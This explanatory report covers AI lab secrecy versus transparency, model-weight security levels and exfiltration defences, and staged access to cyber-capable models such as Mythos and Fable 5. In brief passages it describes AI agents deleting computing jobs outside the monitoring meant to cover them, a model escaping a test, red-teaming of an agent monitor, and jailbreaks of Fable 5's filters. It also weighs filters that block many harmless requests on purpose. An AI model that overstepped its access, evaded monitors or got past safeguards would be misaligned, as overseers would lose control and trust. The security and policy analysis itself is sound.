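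The curse can also keep useful information secret. If ten officials must all approve a warning about a faulty model, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the warning has a 65% chance of being blocked. A rule that makes it hard to publish dangerous methods could therefore do harm if it also applied to reports of safety problems.

### The case for locking down the laboratories

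In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that the United States should protect AGI research as closely as its most secret weapons. He expects superintelligence to decide military competition with China, so he considers it reckless for laboratories to guard their work no more closely than ordinary technology companies do.

Aschenbrenner's most distinctive argument concerns algorithmic secrets, the technical ideas that make models better or cheaper to train. Weights are most worth stealing once AGI exists, but the ideas behind it can be stolen years earlier, while researchers are still developing them. He estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to roughly a third each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in algorithms is worth about ten times as many chips, and a four-year lead about a hundred times as many.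 By comparison, he thinks US export controls on chips raise Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold.

He believes laboratories could keep these secrets. Thousands of people had access to them in 2024, but probably only dozens needed to know the details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms manage to protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour-long conversation.

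Aschenbrenner's main historical example comes from the race to build an atomic bomb. In 1940, Enrico Fermi found that graphite might work in a reactor, and his fellow physicist Leo Szilard eventually persuaded him not to publish. In early 1941, Walther Bothe in Germany wrongly measured graphite as unsuitable. With no published result to correct him, the German project pursued heavy water instead, a choice that Aschenbrenner says doomed the project. This probably overstates the secret's effect, since the project also lacked money and industrial support, but the example shows how withholding a result can leave a rival's mistake uncorrected.

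Some object that strict security slows research. Aschenbrenner replies that progress at 90% of the normal speed, with the results kept in America, is better than faster progress that rivals immediately steal. A single company might lose customers by slowing down, but the country would gain if every company did. Others say America could stay ahead even if its secrets leaked. He answers that a lead of one or two years would allow time for safety work, while a lead of one or two months would mean a reckless race.

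This is a strong argument for protecting methods if the leader would use its lead to be careful. It is harder to say how much of a lead secrecy would provide. Aschenbrenner predicted that laboratories would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. Chinese models have stayed close to American ones, but Chinese companies' own research and distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, could explain this as well as leaks could. Keeping a model's algorithms secret would not prevent distillation.

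### The case against training AGI in secret

Bothe's mistake also shows a danger of working in secret. He had no access to the measurements that would have revealed his error, and a laboratory that wrongly believed its AGI was aligned might similarly have nobody to correct it.

Daniel Kokotajlo argues against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects that the first company to build AGI will hide it for months, fearing public anger, competitors and a government shutdown, and will use it meanwhile to create still more powerful systems. Perhaps a few dozen people would check whether the AGI was aligned, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thinks the most likely outcome in that situation is a misaligned system that its owners believe is safe.

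If the system did obey them, those few people could have unprecedented power. They could use the AGI to take over the government, or take smaller steps to protect themselves, such as asking it how to avoid trial for their earlier recklessness. Kokotajlo thinks even good people would be tempted. He also expects the company to bring in the president early, so that the White House would treat a later whistleblower as a traitor.

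Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race about as hard as they can anyway, and China to learn what is happening through espionage. On this view, secrecy could keep the public uninformed without keeping the research from the adversary it was aimed at. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

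He wants companies to publish their internal models' test scores and to explain why they think the models are safe. He also wants employees to be free to criticise those explanations, and at least ten thousand outside researchers to have monitored access to the models. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into looking for problems. He accepts that hostile people would also learn some things sooner.

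Publicity might do less to spread power than Kokotajlo hopes. When he posted *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* on an online forum, the first commenter argued that whoever chose a superintelligent system's goals would still hold the power, and that if a developer announced its system, the president might simply seize it. The commenter also doubted that any existing process could give humanity as a whole a real say. This is a serious objection to relying on disclosure alone, but opponents need to know about a takeover before they can try to stop it.

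### Models used behind closed doors

Companies already use models that the public does not know about. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicts that developers will deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. Rules that apply only when a model is released would not cover this period of internal use.

*Under the Radar* (2026), from the conservative think tank America First Policy Institute, estimates that in early 2026 undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones. The institute warns that a spy who stole one could gain hacking abilities that the government had not seen or prepared for. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department temporarily barred foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A reportedly leaked copy of the order named only those models, so the same employees might have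 been free to use a stronger successor.

Internal models may also have fewer safeguards. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Developers may need such models for testing, but the lack of safeguards makes it more important to control who uses them and why.

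The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, published *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* in October 2026. In it, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases. Such safeguards require somebody outside the company to know that the models exist, but they do not require the company to publish its methods.

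### Can laboratories hide methods but disclose risks?

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo disagree less than they seem to. Aschenbrenner mainly wants to protect methods and weights, and Kokotajlo doesn't want terrorists to have the weights either. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, suggests a compromise in which developers disclose dangerous capabilities and their plans for managing them, without sharing everything about their models. METR also wants stronger whistleblower protections, since outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a company follows its plans.

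A fuller version of the compromise might look like this:

| Information | What the public learns | What government or approved reviewers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Research methods | Little, or only after a delay | What they need to check safety |
| A model's existence | That a model surpasses those already released | The same, as soon as the developer knows |
| Capabilities | General test results | Detailed results, including dangerous ones |
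| Safety problems | Causes and lessons, after urgent repairs | Full details immediately |

Disclosing capabilities helps rivals even if the methods stay secret, because rivals learn what is possible, as they did from OpenAI's o1-preview. But in that case they could also study the product and published research, and a test score alone would tell them less. Announcing that a model can find flaws in common software is worthwhile if hospitals can respond by repairing theirs. But announcing that a model can design a new virus might attract attackers while giving most people nothing useful to do, so the developer should first tell those who can prepare medical defences.

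The America First Policy Institute proposes that AI companies give government agencies access to undisclosed models or send them regular reports, perhaps monthly. This would help officials prepare without informing every rival. But it would not address Kokotajlo's fear that the president and the company might keep the secret together, so at least some information has to reach the public or independent reviewers.

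Outside access has risks too. Anthropic has already caught suspected distillers using fraudulent accounts, so giving ten thousand researchers access to an unreleased model could lead to a serious leak unless the developer monitored them closely. Starting with a smaller and more varied group would lose some of the scrutiny Kokotajlo wants but would make the model much easier to protect.

Companies could also publish a safety case, an explanation of why they believe a model will not cause a catastrophe. The Foundation for American Innovation's *4 ways to advance transparency in frontier ai development* proposes letting them redact sensitive details about internal models. Readers could then find weak arguments without learning how to build the model. However, if the crucial evidence is redacted, they have to trust the company or a reviewer who has seen it.

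The case for disclosing incidents is stronger, because other developers can often act on the information. A company can close the gap that let a model escape from a test and then describe how it happened, much as security researchers publish a flaw after the maker has repaired it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach both publicly and to the European AI Office. But Booth recounts that Hugging Face had already raised the alarm. If a model escapes without harming anyone outside the company, there may be no victim to report it.

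## Can the models be protected from theft?

Leading developers can probably protect their model weights from most criminals, but none can yet count on keeping out a capable state that makes stealing them a priority. Hiding research methods doesn't protect against this kind of theft, because a thief who takes a finished model doesn't need to know how it was trained.

### What a thief gains over a customer

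Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the safeguards and monitoring of a hosted service, and the developer cannot withdraw or correct the stolen copy. If testers later discover that the model is much better at writing malware than anyone realised, the developer can add a filter to the hosted version but not to the stolen one.

A thief also avoids nearly all of the cost of developing a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1,000 would buy a thief at least 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together. But RAND considers the architecture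 harder to keep secret than the weights, and thinks a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

Better protection of hosted services may make theft more tempting. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report by the security blog ai.rud.is, recounts Anthropic's reasoning that as developers check customers more carefully and make distillation harder, every other way of using a model without safeguards becomes more difficult, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

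### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It identified 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from cracking passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level (SL) to stop each class. AI companies and their critics still use this scale.

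| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Regular software updates, a second login check, limits on who can open sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, a log of every sensitive action, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
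| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, integrity tests for staff, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, equipment only from extremely reliable sources, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much effort the attacker makes. SL4 should stop operations that leading state agencies can mount more than 100 times a year, and SL5 should stop those they reserve for a handful of targets. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible", partly because some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and expected that any company attempting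 it would need help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work. No one has tested them, at least in public, against the attackers they are meant to stop.

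### Where developers stood in 2026

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of protecting the weights of its strongest models from theft by most attackers. According to ai.rud.is, these protections cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but explicitly exclude sophisticated insiders and state attackers that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently stop those attackers. That puts Anthropic at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, except that its protections don't cover the most skilled insiders.

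The August report lists ten measures that protect the weights, including approval by two people and limits on outgoing data. It redacts caveats about six of them without identifying which six. There are good reasons not to publish the weak points, but the redactions prevent outsiders from judging how well any particular measure works.

Outside assessments are few and fairly rough. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most frontier laboratories are between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, and that the most advanced may have started on SL4. The speaker adds that the laboratories don't state this publicly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic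 scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These scores cover all of risk management, not only theft, and they measure written commitments, so a company with a vague policy could still protect its models well.

In early 2026, a staff member of the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. In a separate incident, agents that the system did not cover deleted a large number of computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic found out through the deletions rather than through its monitoring. A theft might not be discovered this way, since a thief would presumably avoid deleting anything.

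Anthropic thinks the industry should improve its security. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company's policy names SL4 and recommends that developers guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive. The company plans to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027, but it thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. The models most worth stealing could therefore exist before the improvements are finished.

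### How the main defences work

The simplest defence is to keep few copies of the weights and let few people near them. Suppose one employee in a thousand would steal the weights if given the chance. With 1,000 people having access, there is a 63% chance that at least one would steal them, but with 30 people the chance is only 3%. Some of the experts whom RAND consulted insisted on limiting access to a number in the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary or impractical. Most work with a model does not require reading its weights, so developers can restrict access with less disruption. Researchers can send the model requests through an interface that returns answers but offers no way to copy the weights.

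Requiring several people to approve any sensitive action prevents one dishonest employee from acting alone. It fails if enough approvers collude, or if an attacker controls enough of their accounts. Staff vetting makes both lone theft and collusion less likely, but it works best at the time of hiring. An employee may run into debt, or face threats against relatives abroad, years after passing the checks, so the higher security levels also call for continuing programmes to detect insider threats.

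Isolated networks have no connection to the outside world, so a thief has to get physically close to the machines or recruit somebody who works there. Isolation suits a model that is still in training or in storage. It is much harder to arrange for a model that millions of customers use over the internet, and RAND exempts models in such use from its requirement for complete isolation.

Encryption protects stored weights well, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing is designed to decrypt them only inside a protected part of the chip, after checking that the machine is running approved software. Even an administrator of the data centre should be unable to read them. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured this as the next step, though it was not yet ready for large-scale use. Its protection depends on the chip's maker having made no serious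 mistakes.

### Why slow copying helps

Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Weights are very large, whereas most of a language model's legitimate output is text, which takes up far less space. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it in about 5.6 hours. At 1 megabyte a second, the same copy would take 23 days, which would give the security team much longer to notice it.

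A text service could still work under the limit. If each token takes about four bytes, 1 megabyte a second allows 250,000 tokens a second. A service that generates video would need much more bandwidth. This may partly explain why the experts argued so heatedly about the idea, with some calling it extremely useful and cheap, and others calling it ineffective and very damaging to normal use.

Limiting outgoing data mainly delays theft, and the delay is shorter for smaller models. At 1 megabyte a second, a thief could copy a model with 20 billion parameters in about 11 hours. Compressing the weights could also make a large model much quicker to steal, according to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026).

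A thief might also hide stolen data inside ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that checks whether the model would have produced each answer. This limits hidden data so much that a theft that would have taken two days would take more than a year. The scheme itself only detects suspicious answers, but a developer could also withhold any that fail the check. By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype that similarly checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights.

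None of this helps if someone carries away a storage drive, copies a forgotten backup, or has the authority to switch off the limit. Nor does it prevent distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

### What thieves have taken so far

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have become public in the year since. In April 2026, contractors accessed Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview without permission, but they used the hosted model and did not get its weights.

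RAND, however, points to one leading model, or possibly two, that leaked and could not be recovered. Its examples are a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required a break-in, so a developer's security also depends on everyone else who holds a copy.

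The known cases against AI companies' own staff involve documents rather than model weights. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Starting in 2022, he had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputing systems while secretly working with technology companies in China. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential material about its Grok models when he was about to join OpenAI. That case remains an allegation, but the Ding case is good evidence that people inside AI companies will steal for foreign businesses.

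The lack of confirmed weight thefts is only weakly reassuring. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Skilled intruders often go unnoticed for years. A criminal who stole a famous model might sell it or boast about it, so the lack of confirmed thefts is stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by spies.

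### Can a company keep out a determined state?

Ladish and Heim, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, argue that states will target AGI developers for military advantage and valuable commercial secrets. A state may also attack because it fears that a rival will get AGI first, even if that fear is mistaken. Ladish and Heim think it is extremely difficult to stop such attackers, because AI systems depend on a huge amount of hardware and software from many suppliers, any of which might contain a flaw. They also mention a breach of the chip designer Nvidia that may have been the work of teenagers, which suggests that the industry was not ready for professional attackers.

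One reader of their essay, who had worked at two of the largest technology companies, replied that a company probably cannot resist a state without another state's help. The reader said that to make its infrastructure truly secure, a company would have to design, make and operate its own hardware, and require more approvals for each change than there could be spies on its staff. The reader thought this would be extremely costly, and noted that even American intelligence agencies have failed to keep out moles.

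States can also reuse attack tools they have already developed for other targets, at very little cost. A company may therefore be wrong to conclude that nobody would bother with an attack it estimates would cost millions of dollars. According to press reports cited by RAND, US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

Model weights are easier to defend than most secrets because they are large, can be kept in a few places, and cannot be memorised. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with research ideas, which can leak in a conversation. A company that cannot protect its ideas from a state might still protect its weights for some time.

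Delaying theft may be enough to matter, because open-weight models recently trailed the best public closed ones by roughly three to seven months. If strong security delays the theft of a released model by six months, the thief may end up with something not much better than what anyone can download. Delay helps less with an unreleased model that is far ahead, because the thief would still gain a great deal. Security also does little against the developer's own government, which may be able to demand the weights openly.

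Company security alone therefore looks inadequate for the most capable future models, and many specialists seem to agree. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do. Respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important. Under such a strategy, the government accepts that some attacks might succeed, but tries to make the consequences severe enough that states won't attempt them, for instance by threatening sanctions. This works only if the government can discover who was responsible.

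Better sharing of information about threats and incidents came second. Confidential computing was fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights was eighth. In 2024 RAND had recommended developing both, so their presence on the list suggests that the work is far from finished. The experts considered more modest measures the most cost-effective. A shared collection of security tools and guidance came first on that measure, followed by standards for testing AI companies' defences with simulated attacks.

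Some of the paper's authors have a financial interest in its advice. Three work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI developers, and two of them own part of it. Another co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing AI agents. Gekker and colleagues disclose these interests, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The conflict is a reason to be cautious about the recommendations on testing and auditing, but it hardly affects the case for deterrence.

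### What strict security costs

Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how much work protecting models takes. In April 2026 the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its Mythos models were valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. If the engineers spent three months on this, the effort took about 38 person-years, not counting the researchers' time or the product delays.

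In return, fewer people and automated accounts had standing access to systems containing weights, and the company's computing clusters blocked outgoing traffic unless someone had specifically allowed it. These improvements are substantial, but closer to the middle of RAND's scale than to the top.

The higher security levels would slow research every day. Researchers might have to wait for approvals, work in guarded rooms without their own devices, and give up convenient software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a developer might also need to restrict its researchers' travel and communication to protect ideas as well as weights. If all this slowed research by 10%, a slowdown that Aschenbrenner thought worth accepting, a laboratory would lose about five weeks of progress a year.

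Nobody knows whether 10% is the right figure. RAND's experts gave widely different estimates of what the strictest measures would cost, and Anthropic has been trying to find out by experiment. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, and it postponed its trial of them so staff could work on more basic improvements. By October it had built prototype environments and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to isolate some of the systems that run its models soon. The trial did not focus on matching physical security, so guards, searches and supervised rooms would add to any loss it found.

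## Who should be allowed to use the most capable models?

People who can use a dangerous ability to protect others should generally get it first, and the public should get it once safeguards can stop most misuse. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all adopted some version of this policy for hacking abilities, which gave defenders a few months to repair important software. It also left the three companies largely deciding who counts as a defender. Someone must still decide who gets access even if the weights are secure, because people can misuse a hosted model without taking it from its developer's computers.

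### From staff to the public

Under structured access, people use a model without holding its weights. Developers tend to widen this access gradually, from their own staff to selected partners, then to professionals who have proved who they are, and finally, with safeguards, to the public. Developers can skip a step, stop at one or go back.

| Who has access | Who decides | What they check | How access ends |
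|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | The developer | Whether the job requires it | The developer removes an employee's permission |
| Selected partners | The developer, sometimes with the government | The organisation's record, security and importance | The developer or government cuts it off |
| Verified professionals | The developer, after an application | Identity, employer and intended use | Suspension, or a return to the public version |
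| The public | The developer | Each request, and patterns of use | Blocked requests, a closed account, or withdrawal of the model |

Internal use gets the least outside scrutiny, since people outside the developer might not know the model exists. When a developer gives selected partners access, it relies on each partner to control its own staff. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* sets out Google's rules for partners such as governments, health services and telephone companies. Google checks each organisation's security history and ethical record. Partners may give access only to their own security teams, must track how those teams use the model, and may not share or sell access.

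Verified professionals apply for themselves to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security work that could help either an attacker or a defender. A company has to say who it is and what it wants the models for, and must tell OpenAI if either changes. It may use the models only for defensive or authorised work by its own staff. OpenAI can suspend a member at its sole discretion and without a refund.

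A developer knows little about an ordinary member of the public, so it mostly judges the request instead of the person. If that fails, it can withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release the model generally, because attackers could use its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) wrote that the restriction seemed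 necessary. The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced and then used it regularly. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group did not use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's environment.

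David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this "was bound to happen". He said thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and every addition to the list made a leak more likely. His warning is fair for large programmes, but this leak came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, so stricter vetting of partners would not have prevented it. Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, which is possible but doesn't follow from one forum's success.

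Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical severity. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the high or critical rating. If that 62.4% rate held for all 6,202, nearly 3,900 would be high or critical. This is the best evidence that the programme worked, because people outside Anthropic did most of the checking.

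Repairs went much more slowly. Maintainers of open-source projects had fixed only 75 (14%) of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The count was early, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Giving more defenders access to a model that finds flaws will therefore do limited good unless somebody also helps with the repairs.

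On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

### The public release and the June shutdown

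In April, Anthropic said wider access would depend on whether it could build good enough safeguards (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). On 9 June it released one underlying model in two versions. The public got Claude Fable 5, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, while Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity safeguards.

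When Fable 5's filters detect a request in one of the restricted areas, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the customer. In the South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), Anthropic's Dianne Penn gives the example of a college student who asks for help finding flaws in some code and gets an answer from Opus 4.8.

The policy changed abruptly. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it called its own safeguards robust enough. It had worked on them for months and had doubled the staff working on them shortly before the launch, so the last tests may simply have gone well. Outsiders had also tested the safeguards, but Anthropic set the standard for release.

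On 12 June the US government put both models under export control, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreigners from using either model. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology counts as an export to that person's country, even if the person is in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

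Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order came without details of the security concern. The company argued that one narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

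Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports the company's later finding that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's tests. If so, the weakness did not make attackers meaningfully more capable. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

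Anthropic widened access again on 21 August by making Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, a tool that scans an organisation's code and suggests repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. The fund addresses the shortage of people to make repairs.

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, which none of these controls cover, was released five months later. The first Glasswing partners therefore had at most about seven months, from April, before anyone could download a comparable model.

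### Google, OpenAI and the November pause

Google did much the same with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September as its most capable model. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that Google released Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to keep hackers from misusing it, and voluntarily gave the US government early access. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google planned to offer Argon to AI Ultra subscribers once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough.

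OpenAI relied more on having users apply for access. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes how the company later added tiers, so members who gave more proof that they were defenders could request more access. OpenAI also gave its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to government testers at CAISI in the US and AISI in Britain so they could examine its abilities and safeguards.

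Letting anyone apply for access is fairer than inviting users, because a small security firm may have no contacts at the developer. But the developer then has to judge many strangers, some of whom will lie convincingly about why they want access. When time is short, it is probably better to invite the makers of widely used software first, because one fix to an operating system protects everyone who installs it.

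In November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei argues that whether people can use AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on what safeguards developers build and how they test them. His essay followed one from September that called for a slowdown in AI development, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

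The training delay doesn't change who may use the models that already exist. The release pause affects access more directly, because it makes the next public release depend on the safeguards instead of a launch date. But neither step binds Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic will decide for itself when its filters are good enough.

### How the safeguards work

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, groups the defences against chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber misuse into five practices. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, or train the finished model to behave differently. Once the model is in use, they can monitor users and control who has access. The fifth practice is testing before release, which informs the other four and helps developers decide the conditions of release.

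Developers can remove training data to keep a model from learning dangerous information. But Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out that the biology a model needs for work on vaccines may also help someone modify a dangerous virus. A model can also piece together a harmful method from harmless facts. The association says developers currently rely more on safeguards they apply after release.

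Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, partly by showing them examples of refusals. This reduces harmful answers a good deal but doesn't eliminate them. Clifford reports in *Preventing AI Misuse*, an introduction from the time of GPT-4, that OpenAI cut that model's rule-breaking answers by 82%. Despite six months of safety work, users got past its safeguards within 24 hours of release. The training also teaches models to refuse some innocent requests.

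Filters, or classifiers, are separate AI systems that examine requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. The developer chooses how suspicious a request must look before the filter acts. A stricter setting misses less misuse but stops more honest users. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless, calling this a "safety margin". A hospital technician who asks about an odd login error might then get the weaker model. But with this margin, someone who gets slightly past the filter will probably reach only harmless material.

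Monitoring means looking for patterns across many requests, including after the model has answered. It can reveal a plan that no single request would, and the developer can respond with a warning, reduced access or a ban. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days for this purpose.

Outsiders who were offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for weaknesses in Fable 5, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. CAISI considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. But AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule them out. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can detect an attacker before they finish one.

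These results come mostly from the developer and from tests, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence about how well safeguards work across the many ways people use AI in practice. Developers also differ widely in how much they disclose. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) distinguishes whether safeguards cover the right requests from whether they withstand people trying to defeat them. Both are worth testing, because a filter could do well on one and badly on the other.

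The June dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has been drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find out about it. A jailbreak that produces only what older models can produce would score low on the first criterion, and with such a scale the government would have had less reason to shut down Fable 5 for everyone.

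### Why an accurate filter mostly flags innocent people

Malicious requests are hard to pick out, even with a very good filter, because they are rare. Suppose users send a model one billion requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the innocent ones would flag 99 malicious requests and about one million innocent ones.

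| | Malicious requests | Innocent requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 100 | 999,999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | About 1,000,000 |
| Missed or allowed | 1 | About 999,000,000 |

The filter is almost perfectly accurate, yet only about one in 10,000 of the requests it flags is malicious. Spending one minute on each flagged request would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work for one person. A rich company could afford that, but reviewers who see 10,000 innocent requests for every malicious one will probably start to miss the malicious ones. If the filter wrongly flagged a tenth as many innocent requests, it would still raise about 1,000 false alarms for each malicious request it caught.

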